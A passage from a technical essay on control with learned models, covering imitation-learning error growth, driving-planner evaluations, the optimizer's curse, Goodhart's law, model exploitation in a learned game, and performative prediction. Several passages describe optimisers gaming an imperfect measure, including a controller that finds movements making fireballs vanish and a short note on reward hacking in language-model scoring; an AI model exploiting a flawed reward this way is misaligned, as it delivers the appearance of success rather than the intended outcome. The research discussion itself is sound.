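Some controllers skip the forecast of the road and learn to predict what an expert would do, then do it. This is called behavior cloning, and it has the same weakness. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If the learned policy $\pi$ differs from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then the total cost over $T$ steps satisfies

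$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. It makes 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200 steps, nearly four times as many. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

More recordings of the expert may not help, because a good expert rarely makes mistakes and so rarely shows how to recover from them. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a video game, on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off. In a second game, the character got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them.

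Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data under the new controller:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy.
2. Let that policy drive, and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each state it reaches.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best on validation.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off. The corresponding bound is

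$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the learned policy itself visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows linearly with the horizon. When a single mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the square returns. A policy of the wrong form may also be unable to make $\varepsilon$ small across all the states it now has to handle.

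An engineer can treat a forecasting model the same way, by running the new controller, logging the queues it produces and refitting the model. This needs no expert, because the sensors record the queues that actually formed. However, the first rounds put a poor controller on a real road, where mistakes matter more than a fall in a kart game. As a compromise, DAgger allows the expert to keep control part of the time in early rounds.

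### Is the square inevitable?

Theorists disagree about how badly behavior cloning must perform, mostly because their assumptions differ. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it can keep error growth linear in the length of the run without any new data. They train with the logarithmic loss (maximum likelihood on the expert's actions) and measure the chance that a whole run departs from the expert's, instead of the average error per step. The linear result requires a deterministic expert, one policy shared across all time steps, and a well-specified policy family, meaning one that contains the expert. Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of misspecification to others, and they expect that collecting data interactively helps in practice.

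Errors can accumulate faster in steering and braking, where actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner can match a discrete choice exactly but never a steering angle. They construct problems in which the error grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the expert is smooth and the system is stable with or without the expert's control. Roughly, the data fit two different systems, each with its own expert, whose corrections stabilise that system but destabilise the other. A learner that closely matches the data will therefore amplify small errors in one of the two systems.

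Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system. Sending it no commands caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and doing nothing eventually outperformed every learned policy. Learned policies that carried out four or eight actions before observing the system again did better than those that observed it at every step. This contradicts the usual advice to replan often, and it happened because the learned feedback itself caused the instability. The examples are deliberately hard, and the same paper proves that plain copying works well if the expert's recordings are varied enough. But if the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth.

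### Two scores for the same planner

Automated driving offers the most direct evidence on accumulated error, because researchers test the same planners in both open loop and closed loop. A planner outputs the path its car should follow over the next few seconds. The open-loop test compares that path with the one a human driver took, and the closed-loop test has a simulated car follow the planner's path.

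This comparison comes from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), which used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop test shown here, the other cars react.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| A car-following rule published in 2000 | 38 | 77 |
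| A small neural network trained on human paths | 86 | 54 |
| 15 variants of the rule, simulated at each step to pick the best | 42 | 92 |
| The same, with learned corrections beyond the first two seconds | 84 | 92 |

The last two planners drive identically because the simulated car uses only the first two seconds of each path, and the learned corrections change only what comes after. Those corrections still doubled the open-loop score. When Dauner and colleagues applied them to the whole path, the closed-loop score fell to 58.

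The closed-loop scores have problems too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, notes that the other simulated cars follow a similar car-following rule, which may favour planners built on it. Replaying the human driver's path scored only 80 in this test, so a score of 92 partly reflects how well a planner fits the simulator and its scoring.

Accumulated error is only one reason open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists others: open-loop tests penalise valid alternatives to what the human did, and they leave out both the reactions of other road users and how the car turns a path into steering. In one nuPlan scene, the car-following rule chose a different lane from the human and scored badly in open loop, but it stayed safely on the road.

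### Planners that copy their own motion

Dauner and colleagues ran a cleaner test of accumulated error by keeping the small neural network and the scoring fixed and changing only the inputs. The network always received the car's current motion.

| Additional inputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 51 |
| The car's last two seconds of motion | 72 | 38 |
| The centreline of the route | 85 | 54 |
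| Both | 86 | 54 |

Adding past motion as an input improved the forecast but made the driving much worse. Human drivers move smoothly, so in recorded data the last two seconds of motion are a good guide to the next few, and a network can score well by continuing them. In closed loop, the network's own driving produced those two seconds of motion. Suppose a car drifts sideways at 5 centimetres a second. A human would correct the drift, but a planner that continues past motion will not. After four seconds the car is 20 centimetres off, a small error by open-loop standards. After 15 seconds it is 75 centimetres off and close to the edge of its lane.

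This resembles the insulin models that learned the earlier controller's behaviour. The centreline seems to help because it shows where the car should be, regardless of its recent motion. With the centreline as an input, past motion no longer lowered the score in the table, but it still lowered the score from 53 to 50 in a version of the test where other cars did not react.

### What newer comparisons found

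Later studies confirm that the distance between planned and human paths is a poor guide to closed-loop performance when planners differ in design. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, found almost no correlation between that distance and closed-loop scores across 83 planners. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven planners. The planner with the smallest path error, 0.73 metres, had the second-lowest closed-loop score, 37.7 out of 100, while the planner with the highest score, 65.9, had a path error of 0.92 metres.

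Better open-loop scores measure whether the planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress, rather than how far it is from the human path. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the best such score explained about 70% of the variation in closed-loop results. They raised this to 80% by also testing recovery. For each recorded scene, they generated camera views from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human ended up, and at various distances along the road. They scored the planner from those positions too, giving most weight to those nearest where its own plan would have taken the car.

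Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a score of this kind and closed-loop results, but they tested only eight planners. The main exception was the planner with the best marks for safety, which came third in open loop but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. Excessive caution hardly affects the score in an open-loop test of a four-second path, but the lost time adds up over a whole route.

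Some evidence also suggests that path accuracy and driving can improve together. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from Waymo, trained a single design at many sizes. As training compute grew, the forecasts improved and the number of failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell. Earlier comparisons, according to the study, mixed planners with different designs and training objectives. However, the Waymo researchers first adjusted each planner's assertiveness in closed loop, so open-loop accuracy alone did not produce the result. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that closed-loop driving improves with more data, but the gains nearly stopped after about 20,000 scenes for planners that copy humans.

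These findings are compatible because path error can show whether more data has improved a given design, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between designs. Adding past motion as an input changes the design, and in that case the open-loop score was better for the design that performed worse in closed loop.

### Staying near the training data

Developers of driving systems now use versions of DAgger routinely. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe systems that let a planner drive in simulation and then train it on a teacher's answers for the situations it reached. Many add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to a trusted one:

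$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a drive, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the trusted policy and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A large $\lambda$ keeps the planner in familiar situations but stops it from improving much on the trusted policy.

A limit on each separate action can still fail, because a series of ordinary actions may lead somewhere from which every continuation is unfamiliar. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares this to a drone that flies straight on because the next metre is clear, until it is too close to a tree to turn. Kang and colleagues' solution is the Lyapunov density model, which rates each action by the data available along the whole path that follows. Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of state $s$ and action $a$ in the training data, and $f(s,a)$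 the next state. Starting from $G = -\log P$, the method repeats

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\right\}$$

until $G$ stops changing. The result reflects the lowest data density the controller will have to pass through, even if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. The controller may take only actions with $G(s,a) \le -\log c$, where $c$ is a chosen cut-off.

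Suppose ten cars are waiting on a side road, and engineers have deleted the most congested days from the log. Keeping the main road green has a density of 0.04 and switching has a density of 0.02, so an ordinary density check with a cut-off of 0.01 allows both. But keeping the main road green lets the side queue reach 20 cars, where no action has a density above 0.001. Its $G$ is therefore 6.9, which exceeds the limit of 4.6, so the controller must switch. After switching, the controller can stay at densities of 0.02 or more, so switching has a $G$ of 3.9, which is within the limit.

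Kang's simulated hopping robot fell over when the cut-off was too low and stood still when it was too high, so choosing a cut-off means balancing the two failures. The method also requires knowing where each action leads. In practice, engineers have to learn $G$ from the same limited data, so it can be wrong in the rare states it is meant to exclude. Kang reports that a weaker guarantee still holds despite such errors, and that learned versions still outperform ordinary density checks on several simulated tasks, including glucose control.

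A model can also be wrong where the density is high. If the log comes from a poor controller, this constraint makes the new controller behave similarly and prevents it from collecting the data needed to find a better policy. In the invented fishery, a rule against unfamiliar stock sizes would have kept the catch at the lower level.

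## How optimisation seeks out a model's errors

Forecast errors can also mislead a controller within a single step, before they accumulate. An optimiser compares many options and takes the one with the best forecast. That forecast may be the best because the option is good or because the error makes the option look better than it is, so the chosen option's forecast is too optimistic on average. This bias grows as the optimiser compares more options.

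### Ten routes that all take 30 minutes

Suppose a routing service chooses between ten routes that each truly take 30 minutes. Its forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The service picks the route with the shortest forecast, and that forecast averages 25.4 minutes. Drivers therefore arrive an average of 4.6 minutes later than forecast, although no single route's forecast is biased.

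James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. For $N$ equally good options, the average gap between the winning forecast and the outcome is

$$\sigma\, m_N$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Routes compared | $m_N$ | Average forecast for the chosen route |
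|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 25.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 20.3 |

Auctions show a similar effect, because the highest bidder often overestimates the prize the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of such cases. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

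The gap is smaller when the options share their errors. If the errors of any two routes have correlation $\rho$, the gap is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_N$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 2.3 minutes. Signal plans that differ only in their last few seconds share most of their errors.

The gap also shrinks when one option is clearly the best. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. When all three are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21. Because of a mistake in the simulation, the original paper reported 0.22 and 0.05 instead of 0.54 and 0.21, so the disappointment shrinks much more slowly than it first appeared to.

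The driver can be disappointed without any regret, as with the ten identical routes, where every choice takes 30 minutes. But if the driver could also take a train that reliably takes 28 minutes, at least one of the ten road forecasts would be below 28 minutes about 95% of the time. The service would then recommend driving, and the driver would lose two minutes.

### Shrinking the forecasts

The Bayesian remedy is to move each forecast towards the average of all the routes, by an amount that depends on how noisy the forecast is:

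$$\text{estimate} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat y - \mu)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the forecast, $\mu$ the average true time across routes and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true times. In the example $\tau$ is zero, so every road estimate becomes 30 minutes and the service correctly recommends the train.

If the true times vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the same as that of the errors, the formula halves each forecast's distance from 30. The shortest of ten forecasts then averages 23.5 minutes, while both the shrunken estimate and the true time for that route average 26.7 minutes.

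Shrinking every forecast by the same factor corrects the predicted travel time but leaves the ranking of the roads unchanged. When some forecasts are noisier than others, shrinking the noisier ones more can change the ranking. Suppose a familiar route has a forecast of 27 minutes with an error of 1 minute, and a rarely used one has a forecast of 25 minutes with an error of 6. After shrinkage, the estimates are 27.3 and 29.0 minutes, so the familiar route is the better choice. An optimiser that uses the raw forecasts would choose the rarely used route and, over many such choices, would tend to favour the options with the least data.

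The correction depends on good values for $\mu$ and $\tau$, and it isn't always necessary. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. It supports earlier results that favour picking the option with the best raw estimate when the only aim is to limit worst-case regret. A decision-maker who also needs to know how good the chosen option is has to correct its estimate.

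Researchers often use the same model to select a policy and to estimate how much it would gain. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed ten years of papers in *Management Science* and found this practice pervasive. The estimated gain then includes the model errors that helped the policy get selected.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four reasons a measure can stop tracking its goal under optimisation, one of which is random error. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four.

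Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as with the ten routes. Choosing the route with the shortest forecast also favours routes whose forecasts are too short. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to counter, because Bayesian shrinkage addresses it directly.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the usual relation no longer holds. The straight line fitted earlier to travel times is accurate only at ordinary flows. If a routing service keeps sending drivers down that road because the line predicts little delay, the flow may rise above ordinary levels. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between these two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. An engineer can estimate ordinary noise from the log, but may not be able to foresee a sharp change outside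 the range it covers.

The ramp meter is a case of causal Goodhart. Low demand caused the short delays when the meter was off, so keeping it off does not reduce delay. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a learned score may reward length, and selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

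In adversarial Goodhart, someone else games the measure. If a city gives early green lights to buses that report running late, a bus company has a reason to report delays that didn't happen.

The size of the rarest errors also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of heavily optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

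To see why tails matter, suppose that routes' true times and forecast errors both have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and that each route also has a 1% chance of a broken sensor, which produces a forecast of zero.

| Routes compared | Average forecast for the chosen route, no broken sensors | Actual time, no broken sensors | Actual time, with broken sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 27.0 |
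| 100 | 19.4 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 23.1 | 30.0 |

Without broken sensors, a wider search makes the promised time less accurate but still finds faster routes. Broken sensors make a wider search choose slower routes, because a route with a forecast of zero ranks first. Among 1,000 routes, at least one sensor is almost certainly broken, so the service does no better than choosing at random. It would do worse than random if sensors failed mostly on flooded roads. Shrinking the forecasts with a single $\sigma$ wouldn't help, because a forecast of zero would still rank first.

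### A learned game without fireballs

A planner that uses a learned model searches over sequences of actions, some of which lead to states that the logged data barely covers. The model's errors there can be large, and they depend on the action, so a thorough search can find them repeatedly, a problem known as model exploitation. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case.

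They used a game in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player scores a point for every time step survived, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network on recordings of random play to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned version of the game and tested it in the real one. A setting called temperature determined how random the learned version was.

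| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some runs. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller also received the model's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to the game engine's memory. This made it easier for the controller to find movements that led the model into error.

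At a temperature of 0.10, the model never switched to the kind of prediction in which fireballs form, so the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have scored close to 2,100. The most dramatic row of the table is therefore evidence that the model was badly wrong more than that the search exploited its errors. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation.

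More randomness makes it harder for the controller to use a trick that relies on one precise prediction. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard, and the score in the real game fell. Results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation at 1.15 was 556), and only tests in the real game could show which temperature worked best. A traffic engineer who wanted to tune a planner this way would need trials on real streets or a reliable simulator.

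### Why some misranking is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The paper proves that an imperfect model is almost always exploitable when policies can vary continuously, for example when a controller can choose each action with any probability. The only exceptions are models in which policies rank in exactly the same order as in reality, and cases where all policies have the same value. The theorem applies to systems with finitely many states and actions.

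For any policy, the proof compares the direction of change that raises the real reward fastest with the direction that raises the predicted reward fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change are a misranked pair. If the directions agree throughout a small region of policies, they must agree for all policies because of the reward's mathematical form, and the two rankings are identical.

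In a simple traffic-signal example, each extra second of green saves 2 car-minutes on road A and 1 on road B, but the model estimates the saving on road A at 1.9. Adding one second to A and taking 1.95 seconds from B would save 0.05 car-minutes overall, but the model predicts a loss of 0.05.

The same theorem applies when the model is right but the objective is wrong, a problem known as reward hacking. For example, a queue measure that leaves out cars beyond sensor range will misrank some pair of policies.

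A misranked pair may do little or no harm. In the example, the regret is 0.05 car-minutes. Other misranked pairs may involve two poor policies that the optimiser would never choose. Regret arises only when the model's top-ranked policy is worse than another available one, and it is large only when the gap between them is large. The theorem still holds if the controller may choose only among policies close to the real optimum, but then regret can't exceed the small difference between those policies.

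### The safe horizon

The more practical result in the same paper concerns large misrankings. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model puts at most a share $\delta$ of the next-state probability in the wrong place, for any state and action. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance. The paper then guarantees that reality and the model never disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, provided the horizon is no longer than

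$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The horizon here is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the controller discounts each further step. With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the formula gives $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps, or 110 seconds for a controller that decides every ten seconds. Reducing the error to 0.001 extends the horizon to only 33 steps, because the horizon grows roughly with the inverse square root of the error.

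The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. If one policy is better than another by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality but worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model, the model must be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ about at least one of them. The lemma rules this out on a short enough horizon. The regret can still reach $2\varepsilon$, twice the bound, as with the lemma itself.

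A useful value of $\delta$ is rarely available for a learned model, because the formula uses the worst error over all states and actions, including those missing from the log. If the model is completely wrong in one such state, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps. Actual misrankings can also be much smaller than the formula's upper bound. In two small examples that the researchers found by searching for exploitable models, the largest misrankings were 0.66 and 4.35, while the upper bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The model with the larger error had the smaller misranking. The formula is therefore more useful for justifying short horizons than for choosing a specific one.

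### Short rollouts, ensembles and pessimism

A common defence is to let the model simulate only a few steps at a time. Timor and colleagues mention one such method, model-based policy optimization (2019). It starts each simulated run, or rollout, from a state that really occurred, simulates the current policy for a few steps, and uses the result to improve the policy. With the growth factor of 1.1 from the queue example, a three-minute rollout is off by at most 7 vehicles, and a 30-minute one by at most 329. But a short rollout misses consequences that appear later, so the method needs a separate estimate of what happens afterwards, and an optimiser can exploit errors in that estimate too.

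Another defence is to estimate where the model is unreliable. An engineer trains an ensemble, which is several copies of the model, each trained from a different random start or on a different sample of the log. Their predictions are usually similar where data are plentiful and different where data are thin.

Suppose five copies predict 14, 15, 15, 15 and 16 waiting cars under a familiar signal plan, and 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 under an unfamiliar one. The averages are 15 and 10, so an ordinary optimiser picks the unfamiliar plan. MOPO, a method from 2020, instead subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

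$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using the standard deviation of the five predictions for $u$ and a $\lambda$ of 2, the plans' costs become 16.3 and 21.3, and the familiar plan wins. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5 the costs are 15.3 and 12.8, and the unfamiliar plan wins again.

MOReL, also from 2020, ends the simulated run in a state with a very low reward when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, so the optimiser avoids plans that lead there. With a threshold of 3 cars, it would reject the unfamiliar plan outright. Both methods learn from a fixed log without further trials, the setting in which exploitation is hardest to correct. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) points out that this pessimism also limits how far a policy can improve beyond the situations in the data.

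Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal errors caused by a wrong form that every model shares. If five straight lines are fitted to separate logs of 10,000 trips at ordinary flows, their predictions for 1.2 times capacity will differ by only a few seconds, so the penalty for disagreement will be close to zero even though all five predictions are about two minutes too low.

### Tests of an uncertainty penalty

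Pessimism can also make a working controller worse. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) added a penalty to TD-MPC2 and BMPC, two existing planners for simulated robots that use a learned model to search for good action sequences. They based the penalty on disagreement between several estimates of future reward and applied it only after training. The table shows average scores over eight tasks in each group.

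| Planner and task group | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World (share of successes) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2, HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 |
| BMPC, DeepMind Control | 711 | 712 |
| BMPC, Meta-World (share of successes) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| BMPC, HumanoidBench | 769 | 608 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and each task had only three runs. The large fall for TD-MPC2 comes almost entirely from one task, in which a humanoid robot reaches for a point and the score dropped from 5,037 to 399. This may be partly because the penalty multiplies the average estimate of future reward by the standard deviation of the estimates, so when all rewards are ten times as large, the penalty is a hundred times as large. Scores are far higher in the reaching task than in the others, so a penalty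 strength that suits the other tasks may be much too high there.

In a task where a simulated dog has to run, episodes with more disagreement still had much lower scores, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. A signal can thus predict poor performance well even if subtracting it from the reward does not improve the plan.

### A planner whose predictions held up

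Spieler and Behnke's own planner, Dream-MPC, is evidence that planners do not inevitably exploit model errors. It takes five action sequences from a learned policy and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that the model predicts will raise the reward. They tested a version without an uncertainty penalty on the task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, predicted and actual reward differed only slightly.

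They suggest that the short horizon kept errors small and that replanning at every step corrected some of them. The narrow search probably helped too. Dream-MPC runs its model 75 times per decision, while PlaNet, an older planner, runs its model 120,000 times and compares 1,000 sequences at once. If the errors were independent, the best of 1,000 sequences would be overrated by 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. The training data also came from the planner's own runs, so a plan that exploited a model error and failed in the real task would have appeared in the data for the next version of the model. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had no such correction, because their model was trained only on random play.

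The test covers a single task with one motor, and Spieler and Behnke warn that models of other tasks may be less accurate. As in Boettiger's fishery, a small gap shows only that the model was accurate for the plans the controller chose. But the result is evidence against the view that optimising with an imperfect model always leads to predictions far from reality. Spieler and Behnke's other experiments suggest that the amount of optimisation matters, since longer horizons and more rounds of improvement sometimes lowered the score.

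### Repairing the model from comparisons

Penalties keep the optimiser away from a model's errors without correcting them. More data from the unfamiliar states would correct them, but collecting it can be expensive or dangerous. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people instead, because someone who can't drive a robot through a maze can still see that it shouldn't pass through a wall.

Their method, RENEW, works in rounds. It uses an ensemble to find states where the copies disagree, generates possible next steps from those states, and asks which of two steps is more realistic. The model then learns from the answers. If $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two steps, it predicts that people will choose the first with probability

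$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_0-\ell_1)}}$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a step through a wall and 0.1 to a step that stops at the wall. It then predicts that people asked which step is more realistic will choose the step through the wall two times out of three. When they choose the step that stops, training shifts probability towards it. The question has to be about realism because people asked which step is better for the task might prefer the shortcut through the wall.

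Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on small mazes, starting from models trained on 500 recorded steps. The table shows the share of steps each model predicted correctly after 1,600 comparisons.

| Maze size | Before repair | States chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the puzzle game Sokoban, comparisons from randomly chosen states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. But a model built from scratch with comparisons needed about a million of them to reach an accuracy similar to that from 1,000 recorded steps.

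The answers in these tests came from a program that knew the true rules and made no mistakes, not from people. The main results measure the model's accuracy and don't show whether a policy trained in the repaired model earns more reward in the real maze. For traffic, the method looks most useful against gross errors, such as a queue that vanishes while the light is red. A person watching a simulated junction would notice that at once, but would struggle to judge whether 30 seconds of green should clear 12 cars or 15.

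## Forecasts that change the behaviour they predict

Drivers at a junction see the traffic light but not the forecast used to set it. But a navigation app shows its forecast to the people whose behaviour it predicts, and they can act on it before the predicted time. If they believe the forecast, their response may make it wrong, or make it right when it would otherwise have been wrong.

### Two equal roads

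Suppose two identical roads connect a suburb to a city, and a road that carries a share $s$ of the commuters takes $20 + 80s$ minutes. If a share $s$ takes road A and the rest take road B, the average trip takes

$$s(20+80s) + (1-s)\big(20+80(1-s)\big) = 60 + 160\left(s-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

minutes. The squared term is zero at an even split and positive otherwise, so 60 minutes is the lowest possible average. At an even split, nobody can save time by switching roads alone.

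Yesterday 60% of commuters took road A, where traffic made the trip 68 minutes long. The other 40% took road B, which took 52 minutes. An app forecasts the same times for today and recommends B. If everyone follows the advice, road B takes 100 minutes and road A is empty. The forecast for B is then 48 minutes too low, but it would have been right if the app had kept it private. If the app then forecasts tomorrow's times from today's, it will send everyone to A.

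### Can a published forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the reply that came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately from Herbert Simon. Let $\hat y$ be a forecast between 0 and 1, and let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows when people hear it. The forecast comes true if

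$$R(\hat y) = \hat y$$

The outcome $R(\hat y)$ also lies between 0 and 1, so $R(\hat y) - \hat y$ is zero or more when the forecast is 0, and zero or less when the forecast is 1. If $R$ is continuous, the difference must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true even though people react to it.

On the two roads, let $\hat y$ be the forecast share of commuters on road A, and suppose they respond according to

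$$R(\hat y) = \tfrac12 - k\left(\hat y - \tfrac12\right)$$

with the result capped at 0 and 1. The number $k$ measures how strongly people avoid the road that the forecast shows as busier. A forecast of 50% comes true for any $k$. But if everyone takes whichever road looks faster, however small the difference, $R$ is no longer continuous. A forecast of 49.9% then sends everyone to A, and 50.1% sends everyone to B.

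### Stable and optimal forecasts

The argument from 1954 shows that a self-consistent forecast exists but not how to find one. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues took up that question for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data after a model with parameters $\theta$ goes into use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

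$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other available model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced would give the same model again:

$$\theta_{S} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{S})}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

An engineer can check stability by collecting data while the model is in use and refitting it. Optimality is much harder to check. It depends on how people would have responded to every other model, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

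Repeated retraining leads to a stable model under a condition on three quantities. The first two describe the loss: $\gamma$ is the least it curves as the parameters change, and $\beta$ is the most its slope changes per unit of change in the data. The third, $\varepsilon$, measures how far the data shift per unit of change in the parameters. Retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

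and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

In the two-road example, the model is a single number, the forecast share. With half the squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ equals $k$, so retraining converges if $k$ is below 1. The table starts from a forecast of 60% and uses each day's share as the next day's forecast.

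| Day | Share on road A, $k = 0.5$ | Share on road A, $k = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 100% |

With $k = 1.5$, all the commuters swap roads every morning from the fourth day on, and every trip takes 100 minutes. Retraining more often would only make the swings come faster. The forecast would settle at 50% if the app moved it only halfway towards the latest share, because each round would then multiply the error by −0.25 instead of −1.5.

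The theory assumes that the same model always gets the same response. This assumption fails when commuters remember last week's bad advice. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat responses with memory as a separate extension.

### Calibrated, stable and nearly useless

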